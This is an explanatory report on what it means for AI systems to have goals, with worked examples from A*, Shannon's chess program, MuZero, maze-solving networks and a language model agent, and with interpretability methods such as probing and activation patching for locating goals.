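# What it means for an AI system to want something: planners, learned policies and language model agents

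## Policies, values, models and search

Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system's behaviour serves to bring about some outcome. Biologists apply the term to a salmon returning to its home stream, philosophers to a person carrying out a plan, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) to chess programs, robots trained by trial and error, and chatbots that operate a computer. Attributing a goal to a system often helps people explain what it did and predict what it will do next. Goals also matter for safety, since a system that skilfully pursues something its designers never intended could do a lot of harm. However, "the system wants X" refers to different facts in different systems, and a check that would confirm it for a chess program may be uninformative for a chatbot.

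*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) describes a mouse at the centre of a small grid, with a block of cheese that is equally likely to be on its left or its right. The mouse sees where the cheese is and turns towards it. Suppose the mouse is software, and an observer has watched it a thousand times and never seen it turn the wrong way. At least four kinds of program could produce that record.

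An AI system might be an explicit planner, a program whose code searches over sequences of actions. It works out where each sequence leads, looks up how many points that outcome is worth and picks the sequence with the highest score. Saying that the planner "wants cheese" then means that its table of points gives cheese a high number, which anyone with the source code can check.

The system might be a model-based learner, which learns from reward and plans with a model of its surroundings. Suppose it learned the model too. It has learned from experience what follows from turning left or right, and how good the resulting situations tend to be. "It wants cheese" is then a claim about learned numbers that no programmer typed in. Those numbers may be wrong, or they may track something that only accompanied cheese during training, such as the colour yellow.

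A model-free policy is a network trained by reward, without a built-in model or search procedure. It takes a picture of the grid and outputs a probability for each move. Reward shaped the network during training, but no programmer gave the finished network a number for cheese to look up. Saying that this mouse wants cheese is a claim about its dispositions, for instance that it would still head for cheese if the walls moved or the grid grew.

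The mouse might also be a language model instructed to fetch the cheese. A surrounding program, called the scaffold, describes the grid to the model in words and carries out the move the model chooses. If the instruction were deleted, the mouse would probably stop going for the cheese. So "it wants cheese" could refer to the instruction, the model's trained tendency to follow instructions, or the whole system.

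The thousand trials fit all of these claims equally well. Biologists have had the same problem with animals. *Portia*, a hunting spider, makes long detours around obstacles, losing sight of its prey on the way, and appears to scan the terrain before setting out. Okasha's *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022) recounts experiments showing that the spider follows a rule of thumb, although its behavior looks like planning. It picks its direction at each moment by whether there are horizontal lines in its field of vision.

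### A maze with two rooms

A very small maze is enough to show the exact meanings of terms such as "reward", "value" and "model". A mouse stands in a passage between two rooms. The left room holds cheese, worth 1, and the right room holds water, worth 0.6. The mouse takes one step to enter a room and a second to consume what is there, which ends the episode.

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard mathematical description of such a task. It consists of a set of states (here the passage, the two rooms and "finished"), a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state, and a reward function. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the mouse reached that state. The reward function, set by the designer or the environment, assigns a number to each step, here 0 for walking, 1 for eating the cheese and 0.6 for drinking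 the water.

A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. If π(left | passage) = 0.8, the mouse goes left four times in five. All four software mice have a policy in this sense, because the definition does not specify what computes the probabilities.

The return is the total reward from some moment onwards, with later rewards counting for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. In an example from Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. One can read γ as the probability that the interaction continues at each step.

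A value function gives the return to expect from a state, or from taking an action in a state, if the mouse follows a given policy. In a learning system it is an estimate. Values at neighbouring states have to agree with one another, and the Bellman equation expresses how:

V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) × [ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

The value of a state s is an average over the actions a that the policy might take there. Each action contributes its immediate reward R plus the discounted value of the states it might lead to, weighted by the probability P of reaching each one. The left room has value 1 and the right room 0.6, since only the last step remains in each. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, turning left from the passage is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and turning right is worth 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The value of the passage is therefore 0.72 if the mouse chooses by tossing a coin, 0.828 if it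 goes left four times in five, and 0.9 if it always goes left.

A world model is any part of a system that predicts how the system's actions change its surroundings. In this maze, it would predict that turning left leads to the left room, but by itself it would not indicate whether that is good. Search means using such a model to predict where possible action sequences end and comparing the results. Decision-time planning is search used to choose the current action.

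Stored values and world models hold different information, and much of the argument about goals depends on this difference. A mouse that has stored only 0.9 for left and 0.54 for right will choose well, but those two numbers contain no information about cheese or why left is better. A mouse with a world model and a reward table can recalculate the numbers when the cheese goes bad. The revaluation test can therefore distinguish the two mice by changing the value of an outcome and checking whether behaviour changes immediately.

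An agent can be trained by a reward function without containing it, so the reward function should not simply be equated with the agent's goal. Textbook language encourages people to equate them. *Reinforcement Learning* begins by defining the agent's goal as choosing a policy that maximises expected reward. But the survey gives two accounts of where the reward comes from. In its general picture of an agent, the agent computes its own rewards by comparing its state with an internal goal. In its account of MDPs, the environment sends the reward, and the agent need not represent it at all. The model-free mouse learned in the second way, so once its training stops, the reward that shaped it may not exist anywhere in the running system.

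### Looking inside a network

An explicit planner's target is stored in code that people can read, whereas what a neural network has learned is stored in millions or billions of numerical weights. When the network runs, each layer passes a list of numbers, its activations, to the next. Three methods connect those activations with goals, and researchers have already applied them to systems similar to two of the mice. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined the internals of a model-free policy that another group had trained to find cheese in mazes. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, which they told to move to a goal square on a grid.

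A probe is a small classifier trained to read a specified fact from a network's activations. The experimenter runs the network on many inputs, records the activations at some layer, labels each record with the fact and trains the classifier on part of the records. If the classifier beats chance on the rest, the activations carry the information. Arghal and colleagues trained probes to identify the contents of each grid square. On 11-by-11 grids, a probe with two layers was correct about 75.7% of the time and a simpler, linear probe 39.1%. The recovered map was blurry, but even on the largest grids it placed the goal, on average, less than two squares from its true position.

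None of this shows that the network uses the map. The experimenter chose what the probe should look for, and the network's later layers may never use the pattern it finds. A mouse that always turns left, for example, ignores where the cheese is. But its input is a picture of the maze, so a probe could very likely read the cheese's position from the early layers, just as it could from the picture itself. A powerful probe may also perform the computation that the experimenter credits to the network. To guard against this, Arghal and colleagues compared probes of one, two and four layers when they decoded the model's upcoming moves. If the probes had been solving the maze themselves, the largest should have done best, but it did not.

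A failed probe is also hard to interpret. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to identify a network's task from its raw weights. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks do not encode goals directly, though they grant that the fault may lie in the classifiers. Raw weights are also hard to interpret because many different settings of them compute the same function.

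Activation patching tests whether a network uses a piece of information. The experimenter runs the network on one input, saves some of its activations, and writes them over the corresponding activations during a run on another input. If the output changes as the transplanted information would predict, the network was relying on that information. About halfway through the maze network, Mini and colleagues found 11 channels, out of 128, whose activity marked the position of the cheese. In 200 mazes they overwrote these channels with values from a different maze and looked at the network's likeliest move at the square where the route to the cheese splits from the route to the top-right corner. That move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was elsewhere in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The 11% is a baseline, showing how often overwriting these channels changes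 the move for reasons other than the cheese's position. Even if the network relies on that position, the move would not change every time, because cheese in a new place may still lie along the same route, and there were signs that circuits beyond the 11 channels also track the cheese.

Arghal and colleagues made preliminary attempts at patching the language model, using inputs in which the agent or the goal square had moved, but these mostly failed. Patching one layer at a time had no effect at the kind of position from which the probes had read the map. The model's choice of move changed only when they patched every layer at once, and then only at the text describing the grid or immediately before the answer. The probes can therefore read a map from the model, but nobody has yet shown that the model uses what they read to choose its moves.

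Steering also changes activations in the middle of a run, but the experimenter constructs the change. Mini and colleagues ran their network on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it, and took the difference between the two sets of activations as a "cheese vector". Across 100 mazes, subtracting this vector made the network much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding it should have had some effect if the vector controlled how much the network wants cheese. Subtracting it often made the network act as though there were no cheese at that spot, so a simpler interpretation is that subtraction changes whether the network detects the cheese, which leaves open what the network pursues. More generally, steering can produce activations that no real maze would, so its results are better evidence of what can change a network's behaviour than of what normally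 causes it.

### Which claims a test can settle

In this report, a goal attribution is decidable if some feasible test would settle it. This sense is unrelated to the one in computability theory. Whether a test is feasible depends on what access the tester has to the system. For example, the claim that the mouse's search reads a table with a high number for cheese is decidable for someone who has the source code, but perhaps not for someone who can only watch the mouse.

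A claim that a system has a goal can be true even if no one can determine whether it is. Okasha distinguishes what makes a process goal-directed from how people can tell that it is, and says the philosopher Ernest Nagel confused the two. Nagel rejected the view that an internal program makes a process goal-directed, partly because people who call a process goal-directed have never seen the program. Okasha replies that people may well judge by behaviour even if the program is what makes their judgement correct.

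Rajcic and Søgaard take the more radical view that goal-directedness has no objective measure, and that any score reflects only how well a modelling framework fits the system. They argue this best through awkward questions about the mouse. Does it want this cheese or any cheese? Is wanting cheese tomorrow still wanting cheese? These questions undermine a loose attribution, but they have much less force against the claim about the explicit planner's table, because the number is either in the table or not. So we have to specify which fact an attribution is about before we can sensibly ask for a test of it.

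A method for attributing goals to an AI system must make clear which of three questions it addresses: whether the system has a goal, which goal it has, or how strongly or competently it pursues that goal. Inverse reinforcement learning addresses the second by inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues instead ask to what extent a system can be seen as optimising a goal. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the idea that ascribing goals to a system is justified when it helps to predict the system's behaviour.

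Suppose a mouse in the two-room maze goes left, toward the cheese, 80% of the time. That figure alone doesn't show why. The mouse may prefer cheese only mildly and sometimes want water, it may want only cheese but be clumsy at doorways, or it may have a habit of turning left regardless of what the rooms contain. Making the water more attractive would test the strength of the preference, widening the doorways would test for clumsiness, and swapping the cheese and the water would show whether the mouse turns left out of habit.

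Ability is the most common source of confusion. In the experiment by Arghal and colleagues, 97.3% of the language model's moves were optimal on 7-by-7 grids and 78.7% on 15-by-15 grids. It would be odd to conclude that the model wanted the goal square less on the larger grids, but a reader could easily draw that conclusion from a score that only compares behaviour with the best possible behaviour.

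Published scales can confuse whether a system has a goal with how firmly it holds one. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria for AI agents, reproduces a scale of "purpose" from a test by Chiappetta and Mahari. Level 0 is for purely reactive systems with no representation of a goal. At level 1 a system can restate its goal but is easy to redirect, and at level 2 it keeps the goal within a single context. A hard-wired mouse that nothing could distract from cheese would score 0 because it has no representation of its goal, while a chatbot that recites its instruction and drops it at the first objection would score higher.

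## Explicit planners: the target a search reads

In the strictest sense, a program wants an outcome when it stores a description of that outcome, its target, and searches for the actions that come closest to achieving it. Explicit planners do this. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) explains that in classical planning the target is typically a predicate, a condition that a state of affairs either meets or fails to meet, such as "the mouse is in cell D1." Other planners use a table of points as their target and search for the highest total.

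### A* in a small maze

*A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths* (Hart, Nilsson and Raphael, 1968) introduced A* (pronounced "A-star"), a method for finding the shortest route through a network of places. Suppose A* controls a software mouse in the maze below. Each move takes the mouse one cell up, down, left or right and adds 1 to the length of its route.

| | A | B | C | D |
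|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | mouse | open | wall | cheese |
| **2** | open | wall | wall | open |
| **3** | open | open | open | open |

The program stores a map of the maze and a target, cell D1. For each cell n that the search reaches, it calculates

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g(n) is the number of moves in the shortest route found so far from the start to n, and h(n), the heuristic, estimates the number of moves left to the target. The program calculates h by counting the moves from n to the target as if there were no walls. The estimate can be too low but never too high, because walls can only make a route longer. At each step the program takes the waiting cell with the lowest f. If that cell is the target, the search stops. Otherwise the program "expands" the cell by adding its neighbours to the waiting list.

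| Cell expanded | g + h = f | Neighbours added |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0 + 3 = 3 | B1 (1 + 2 = 3), A2 (1 + 4 = 5) |
| B1 | 1 + 2 = 3 | none |
| A2 | 1 + 4 = 5 | A3 (2 + 5 = 7) |
| A3 | 2 + 5 = 7 | B3 (3 + 4 = 7) |
| B3 | 3 + 4 = 7 | C3 (4 + 3 = 7) |
| C3 | 4 + 3 = 7 | D3 (5 + 2 = 7) |
| D3 | 5 + 2 = 7 | D2 (6 + 1 = 7) |
| D2 | 6 + 1 = 7 | D1 (7 + 0 = 7) |

The search tries B1 early because it is only two cells from the cheese, but B1 is a dead end, so the search returns to A2. When it takes D1 from the list, it stops and traces the route back. The mouse then goes down twice, right three times and up twice. The mouse never enters B1 because the program finishes planning before the mouse moves. Hart and colleagues proved that A* always finds a shortest route if h never overestimates.

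Suppose we change the stored target from D1 to B1 and leave everything else alone, including the cheese. The search expands A1, which now scores 0 + 1 = 1, and adds B1 at 1 + 0 = 1 and A2 at 1 + 2 = 3. It takes B1, which is the target, and stops. The mouse's first move is now right instead of down. Anyone with the map could have predicted this route from the new target. In this goal-swap test, we replace the stored target, hold the rest of the program fixed, and check whether the behaviour changes as we would predict from the new target.

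The target enters this program in two places, the stopping test and the heuristic. In A*, the stopping test fixes the destination, and the heuristic mainly affects how much work it takes to find a route there. If we pointed only the heuristic at B1 and left the stopping test at D1, the search would try B1 first, continue, and end up with the same seven-move route to D1. If we set h to zero everywhere, A* would still find a shortest route, though it might examine more cells on the way. A heuristic that overestimates can make A* return a needlessly long route, but that route will still lead to the cell in the stopping test.

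In *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022), Wentworth calls a search "retargetable" if it accepts any goal from a wide class, and treats this as a key feature of general-purpose search. The mouse's program can get a heuristic for any target cell in the same way, by ignoring the walls. Wentworth had already proposed the goal swap as a safety method for trained networks in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022).

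### What reading the code settles

Anyone with the source code can settle the claim "it wants to reach D1" by finding the stored target and tracing which parts of the program use it. Swapping the target guards against misreading the code, because changing a variable named "goal" that the search never used would leave the mouse's route the same.

The code also shows exactly which goal the mouse has, the kind of question Rajcic and Søgaard raise. The program checks for cell D1 and contains no condition about cheese, so strictly speaking the mouse wants to be in D1. If someone moved the cheese to B3, the mouse would still go to D1. To want cheese in this sense, the mouse would need a program that checks whether a cell contains cheese, using a map that its sensors keep up to date.

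Two stored targets can differ without changing what a planner does. For example, doubling every entry in a table of points leaves all the planner's choices the same. Abel and Ho compare a goal's form and meaning to syntax and semantics in language. In their example, a person could aim either to eat out less or to cook at home more. The two goals mean roughly the same thing, but the second may be easier to plan with, because it is easier to start from one dish to cook than from all the restaurants to avoid.

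### A definition based on structure

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* (2021), a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, extends this idea to systems that nobody wrote as planners. It defines a system as mechanistically goal-directed if one can separate it into a goal and an optimisation process that pursues the goal. Both should be explicit inside the system. The goal should take up a relatively compact part of the mechanism, and the process should be able to achieve it in a broad range of environments.

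The post contrasts this structural definition with judging goal-directedness by behaviour, and illustrates the difference with honesty: a person is honest in the behavioural sense if they rarely lie, and in the mechanistic sense if they care about truthfulness. The structural definition doesn't require far-sightedness, although many people who worry about AI risk associate it with having goals. The mechanisms of a short-sighted and a far-sighted planner may differ only in the discount factor. The far-sighted planner may be more dangerous, but it isn't more goal-directed.

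The A* mouse easily satisfies this definition because its goal is a single variable and the same search would work on any map. The definition matters more for possible mesa-optimisers, which are trained networks that run their own search, because no programmer labelled their parts. But the definition is hard to apply even to some hand-written programs.

### A chess program that counts pieces

Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, describes checkmate as the "ultimate goal" of the game. In principle, a program could follow every line of play to the end and choose its moves by who wins. But Shannon estimated that there are about 10^120 lines of play from the opening position. A machine that checked a million per second would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. Shannon therefore proposed searching a fixed number of moves ahead and scoring the positions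 reached with an evaluation function. In his example, the main part of the score is White's material minus Black's, where each side's material is

material = 200K + 9Q + 5R + 3(B + N) + P

The letters count that side's kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights (N) and pawns. Smaller terms cover weak pawns and the number of available moves. The program assumes that Black will choose the reply with the lowest score, so it picks the move for White that leaves the highest score after that reply. In Shannon's illustration, White has three possible moves, and Black's best replies to them lead to scores of +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first.

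A* searches until it reaches its target, but the chess search usually stops long before the end of the game, so this evaluation function, unlike the A* heuristic, decides the move. Suppose White could sacrifice its queen and force checkmate five moves later, but the program looks only two moves ahead. It will count the sacrifice as a loss of nine points and prefer a move that wins a pawn. If it searched deeply enough to reach the capture of the black king, worth 200 points, it would give up the queen. Shannon chose 200 because it exceeds all the other terms combined. We can therefore predict the program's play well by assuming it wants to win when a checkmate is within reach of the search, but the rest of the time we predict it better by assuming it wants material.

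The two attributions also differ at a stalemate, which is a draw. A program using only the terms above would score a stalemate at +9 if White had an extra queen, so as White it would choose that stalemate over a winning position with an extra rook, which it would score at +5.

On the structural definition, the program's target is its evaluation function. We can confirm this by changing the function. If we lowered the value of a queen from 9 to 2, the program would start giving up queens for rooks. Shannon took the original values from general experience of the game and chose them because he wanted the program to win. So the definition separates the designer's goal from the program's target, and we can predict specific blunders from the difference between them. We can do this so clearly only because people can read the formula, and many later systems use learned value functions instead.

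### A planner with a wrong map

In the maze with the target at D1, if the mouse's stored map omits the wall at C1, the search finds a three-move route along the top row. The mouse moves right to B1 and gets stuck against the wall. An observer who recorded only its position could not tell it from a mouse with a correct map and the target B1. Correcting the first mouse's map would distinguish them, because it would then turn back and take the long way round, while the second mouse would stay at B1.

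The structural definition handles this case well because it treats the goal and the world model as separate parts of the planner, so a false map can make the mouse fail without changing what it wants. However, the case complicates the swap test. If we change the target from D1 to D2, the faulty map still makes the top row look like the shortest way, and the mouse still gets stuck in B1. A swap that produces no visible change therefore doesn't prove that the planner has no target. The tester has to use the planner's own map to predict the effect of the swap or, better, inspect the planned route.

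A harder problem is that "D1", a place on the planner's map, refers to a real cell only because the map roughly matches the maze. One missing wall barely affects that match. If the map were wrong almost everywhere, the code would still show which place on the map the search aims for, but there might be no good answer as to which real place the mouse wants to reach.

### A planner copied into a table

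Suppose someone runs the original planner, with its correct map, from every open cell and writes down the first move each time. The resulting table has nine entries, such as "in A1 go down", "in B1 go left" and "in D1 stop". A mouse that looks up its moves in this table behaves exactly like the planner from every cell in the maze. But the table contains no target to change. To send this mouse to B1 instead, we would have to rewrite all nine entries, whereas in the planner we would change only the target. Russell and Norvig (2010) make the same point about an automated taxi in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their AI textbook. A taxi that plans will go somewhere else if it is given a new destination, but a taxi that follows fixed rules about when to turn needs every rule replaced.

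The structural definition therefore classifies the two mice differently, even though they behave identically in this maze. Adam Shimi, who had co-written a review of the literature on goal-directedness, disputed this kind of example in a comment on the Alignment Forum post. Shimi argued that two maze-solvers with different mechanisms will behave differently in some situation, and that if they never did, the difference between their mechanisms would be irrelevant. The disagreement depends largely on what counts as a situation. In this maze, the two mice never differ. If we open the wall at C1 and update the planner's map, the planner takes the shortcut, while the mouse that follows the table still goes the long way round. Someone who cares only about this maze loses nothing by saying that both mice want to reach D1, but the structural difference matters to anyone who has to predict what happens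 after a change.

The swap test cannot distinguish a planner from a table with one entry for every combination of current cell and target, 81 in all. Changing the stored target redirects a mouse that uses this table just as it redirects the planner, but no search takes place while the mouse runs, because somebody worked out all the answers beforehand. The swap therefore shows only that a stored target controls behaviour. Showing that a search reads the target requires looking at the code, or changing the maze in a way that the person who filled in the table did not foresee.

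Tables of this kind are feasible only for tiny problems. Shannon considered a "dictionary" that lists the correct move for every chess position, and dismissed it because there are roughly 10^43 positions. Russell and Norvig put the chess table at 10^150 entries or more, since theirs has an entry for every possible history of observations. In *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* (2025), Harwood points out that even the most efficient encoding of a table grows with the number of entries, so a program that computes the answers will eventually be shorter. The agent structure problem (Altair, 2024) is whether a system that behaves like an agent must also be built like one. The nine-entry table shows that in a small enough world it need not be, but a pure table is unrealistic in a world with far more situations than a system could store. Even the small table got its entries from a planner, so a search for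 D1 was part of its history, although the running program does no search.

Many real planners fall between the two mice. Wentworth describes storing the solutions to common subproblems as a standard way to speed up a search. The mouse's program might store the route along the bottom row, for example, and search only for a way to reach it and a way onward from it. The program would still have a target to swap, and the stored route would remain useful for many new targets. But the more of its route a planner looks up, the less it searches, and the structural definition does not specify when it stops being goal-directed.

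## Model-based learning: reward, value and search

People wrote the formula that Shannon's chess program used to score positions, so anyone could read its target. In a system that learns its scores from experience, the target has several parts. The designers still choose a reward, but the system learns to estimate how much reward will follow from each situation and which actions are worth considering, and a search combines these estimates to choose an action. These parts usually agree because they come from the same training, but when they disagree, there can be several answers to what the system wants.

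### How AlphaZero and MuZero choose a move

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned to play Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) at a superhuman level by playing against itself. Its successor, MuZero, matched it without being given the rules, and set a new record across 57 Atari video games. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes how both programs work.

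Each program has a neural network with a policy head and a value head. The policy head gives a probability for each move, called the policy prior. The value head estimates the return, which in a board game is the expected result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. To look ahead, AlphaZero uses a simulator that contains the rules. MuZero learns a world model instead. One part turns the board or screen into a list of numbers, the hidden state. Another takes a hidden state and a possible action and predicts the next hidden state and the reward.

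The search, called Monte Carlo tree search, builds a tree of possible futures. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows moves through the tree. At each position s it takes the move a with the highest

Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the average return from earlier simulations that took this move, and P(s, a) is its prior probability. N(s, a) is the number of simulations that took the move, and N(s) is the total for all moves at that position. In MuZero, c starts at about 1.25 and rises very slowly. When a simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the program adds it and gets its value from the value head. It then updates Q for every move on the path, using the predicted rewards along the way plus the discounted value at the end. MuZero ran 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari, and favoured the moves taken in the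 most simulations.

Suppose the prior is 0.9 for left and 0.1 for right. Eight simulations have gone left, with an average return of 0.5, and one has gone right, with a return of 0.6. Left scores 0.5 + 1.25 × 0.9 × 3/9 = 0.875, and right scores 0.6 + 1.25 × 0.1 × 3/2 ≈ 0.79. The next simulation therefore goes left, even though right has the higher average return. If the averages stay the same, the three simulations after that will also go left, and the following one will go right.

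MuZero trains each output of its network toward a different target. For the predicted reward, the target is the reward received. For the value, it is the final result in board games, and in Atari games it is the rewards over the next several steps plus the search's estimate of what follows. For the policy head, it is how often the search tried each move. The reward therefore shapes the value head, which guides the search, which in turn trains the policy head. By the end of training, the policy head can reproduce many of the search's choices without searching.

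### Which part holds the goal?

The reward, the obvious candidate for what AlphaZero wants, enters its search directly only when a simulation reaches the end of the game and the simulator supplies the result. Elsewhere the search relies on the value head. If we swapped the simulator's scores for winning and losing but left the network alone, AlphaZero would start avoiding checkmates that its search could reach, but in the opening it would still build winning positions. MuZero's search has no such scores to swap, because it doesn't treat finished games specially and always uses the network's predictions. Even a checkmate affects the search only through what the network has learned.

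The value head is the next candidate, since it scores the positions where the search stops. However, it estimates the program's expected return given how it plays, so the score depends on both the program's goal and its skill. For example, a lost position gets a low value because the program will probably lose from there.

The two-room maze shows how a learned value can stop matching the reward. As before, the cheese on the left is worth 1, the water on the right is worth 0.6, and the discount factor is 0.9. One mouse searches two steps ahead, far enough to reach the reward. Another searches one step ahead and then looks up a value it learned earlier for the room. The cheese then goes bad, and we change its reward to 0 in both mice's world models without retraining either mouse.

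| | Left | Right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both mice, before the change | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 | left |
| Two-step search, after the change | 0.9 × 0 = 0 | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 | right |
| One-step search, after the change | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 | left |

The second mouse still walks to the left room, because its search reaches the new reward only once the mouse is inside. If each visit moves the stored value a tenth of the way towards 0, the mouse makes five wasted trips before it turns right. When it searches from the passage, the mouse aims for the left room, whatever the room contains. It would be misleading to say that it wants bad cheese, because its world model gives bad cheese a reward of 0.

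The policy prior can have the same effect even when the search is deep enough. Suppose the prior for left is 0.99 and the average return for both moves is 0, because left now leads to nothing and no simulation has tried right. The formula then sends roughly the first hundred simulations left. With 50 simulations, as in Atari, the search would finish without simulating the move toward the water.

### Changing the reward in real systems

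Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, ran a similar test on real learning systems, adapting a method that neuroscientists use on humans and animals. They trained each system on a task with two end points, which gave rewards of 4 and 2. They next cut the larger reward to 1 and confined the system to the area around that end point. Then they let it train on the whole task and measured how long it took to start heading for the other end point. Their score adds up the training steps, weighting each by the share of test runs that still failed.

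In a small grid world, a system that learned a table of transitions and rewards, and recalculated every value from it, scored 0, the best possible score. A system with the same kind of model that updated only the value of its current state scored about 1,700. On a different task, in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill, MuZero scored about 2,200 with its best settings, against 7,300 for a model-free method. MuZero therefore adapted to the new reward faster than a learner without a model, but some of its behaviour still depended on what it had learned under the old reward.

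Stored values are probably part of the reason. Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, point out that MuZero computes new value targets only for states it has visited, so a changed reward in one place doesn't immediately affect the values elsewhere. But they also found that PlaNet failed the test, although it searches over action sequences using predicted rewards and doesn't rely on a stored value function. PlaNet failed because its learned reward model continued to overrate the first end point if it kept its old experience for training, and forgot the rewards everywhere else if the researchers cleared that experience.

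In the maze we typed in the new reward, but a real system has to learn it. If such a system doesn't change its behavior, the tester should check whether its predicted rewards have changed, before concluding that it acts on old values.

### Models that keep only what affects value

Replacing MuZero's reward while keeping its world model may not be enough to give it a new goal, because the model may lack facts that the goal requires. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, explain why using the Bellman update, T_π v, which is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation for a policy π, with the value function replaced by any function v that assigns numbers to states. A model consists of rewards and transition probabilities. Two models are value equivalent, with respect to a set of policies and a set of functions, if they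 give the same T_π v for every policy π and function v in those sets.

Suppose cheese and water had both been worth 1 during training. A model in which both turns lead to the left room would correctly give 0.9 for each turn, so the mouse would lose nothing by planning with it. But if we later wanted the mouse to fetch water, we could not express that goal in the model, because it has no separate right room to attach a reward to.

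Adding functions to the set rules out such models. For example, if v is 1 for the left room and 0 for the right, the update for turning right should be 0, but the merged model gives 0.9. Grimm and colleagues proved that if the sets contain all policies and all functions, only a perfect model of the environment passes. They interpret MuZero as an application of value equivalence, since it is trained to predict only rewards, values and policies. MuZero can therefore discard facts that were irrelevant to the old reward, though it won't necessarily do so.

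A world model's predictions can also depend on how the agent behaved in training. In the grid world, van Seijen and colleagues compared a model that predicted one step ahead with one that predicted where the agent would be after two. The one-step model scored about 1,700 on their test, where lower is better, and the two-step model scored about 24,900. The two-step model took only the first action as an input, so its predictions relied on the agent choosing the second action as it had in training.

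In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) found a related weakness in MuZero. They trained 80 MuZero agents on three tasks: balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and playing the Atari game Breakout. The less likely an agent was to take a sequence of actions, the worse its model predicted the reward from that sequence. To let the search explore more freely, they then gave every action the same prior and replaced the value head with random play inside the model. This worked to some extent for the pole but failed completely in the other two tasks. A new goal would often require unfamiliar actions, for which the model is least reliable.

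### How much the search contributes

The search objective matters less if the trained policy head accounts for nearly all of the agent's performance. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, measured how much search contributes by restricting deep search to particular stages of MuZero's training and use. They tested eight tasks and scaled the results so that an untrained network scored 0% and full MuZero 100%.

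| Where MuZero used deep search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (one-step lookahead in training) | 46.7% |
| Computing training targets | 68.5% |
| Choosing actions during training | 66.7% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both, and choosing actions after training | 100% |

Most of the benefit of search therefore came during training. In a separate comparison, switching search off after training lowered performance by only 7.4 percentage points. Search remained important in Go and in Acrobot, a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum, but on the other tasks a trained MuZero is in practice close to a model-free policy.

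The same study gives a reason not to infer the goal directly from the value head. Hamrick and colleagues replaced the tree search with a breadth-first search, which tries all moves in turn and ignores the prior. Performance collapsed, even when the search had a perfect simulator. In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, trying every move once and taking the one with the highest value worked much worse than following the policy head. They suggest that the value head makes large errors after moves the program rarely plays. The situation with the highest value may therefore be the result of such an error, and not what the program aims for.

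Newer systems can also perform well with a poor world model. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) removed the reward, value and policy heads from a system called TD-MPC2 and planned with its transition model alone. Where that model was accurate, this worked as well as the original controller. But on two tasks that TD-MPC2 had learned from images, the transition model's longer predictions were almost useless, and performance fell sharply without the heads. The full system had done well on those tasks, so the heads must have been compensating for the poor model.

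### Giving the goal as an input

In some recent systems the goal is an input, which makes it much easier to change. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (Sommer and Schilling, 2026) describes one such system, RP1. It starts with a world model already trained, without any reward, to predict hidden states. The user supplies an image of the desired situation, and the system converts it into a hidden state, z_g. A learned critic, V(z, z_g), estimates the number of steps from state z to the goal.

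RP1 begins with a blank plan for the next 25 actions and runs it through the world model. The critic scores the predicted final state, and the system calculates how changing each action would affect that score. A second network, the planner, uses this information to revise the plan, and the cycle repeats. The planner receives only the current plan, the critic's score and the effects of changing the actions, not the goal image. It therefore learns how to improve plans in general, and the critic determines what counts as an improvement. RP1 needs 9 runs of the world model per decision, while the strongest competing method, which samples many plans and refines the best, needs 9,000.

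What the system pursues depends on how it measures closeness to the goal, as well as on the goal image. In one test an agent had to pass through a doorway to reach another room, so a place just across the wall could be a long walk away. On the longer version of this task, the 9,000-run rival succeeded 13.3% of the time when it scored plans by the distance between hidden states, and 73.0% of the time when it used RP1's critic instead. RP1 itself succeeded 99.3% of the time. The rival had the same world model and goal images in both cases, but a different measure of closeness.

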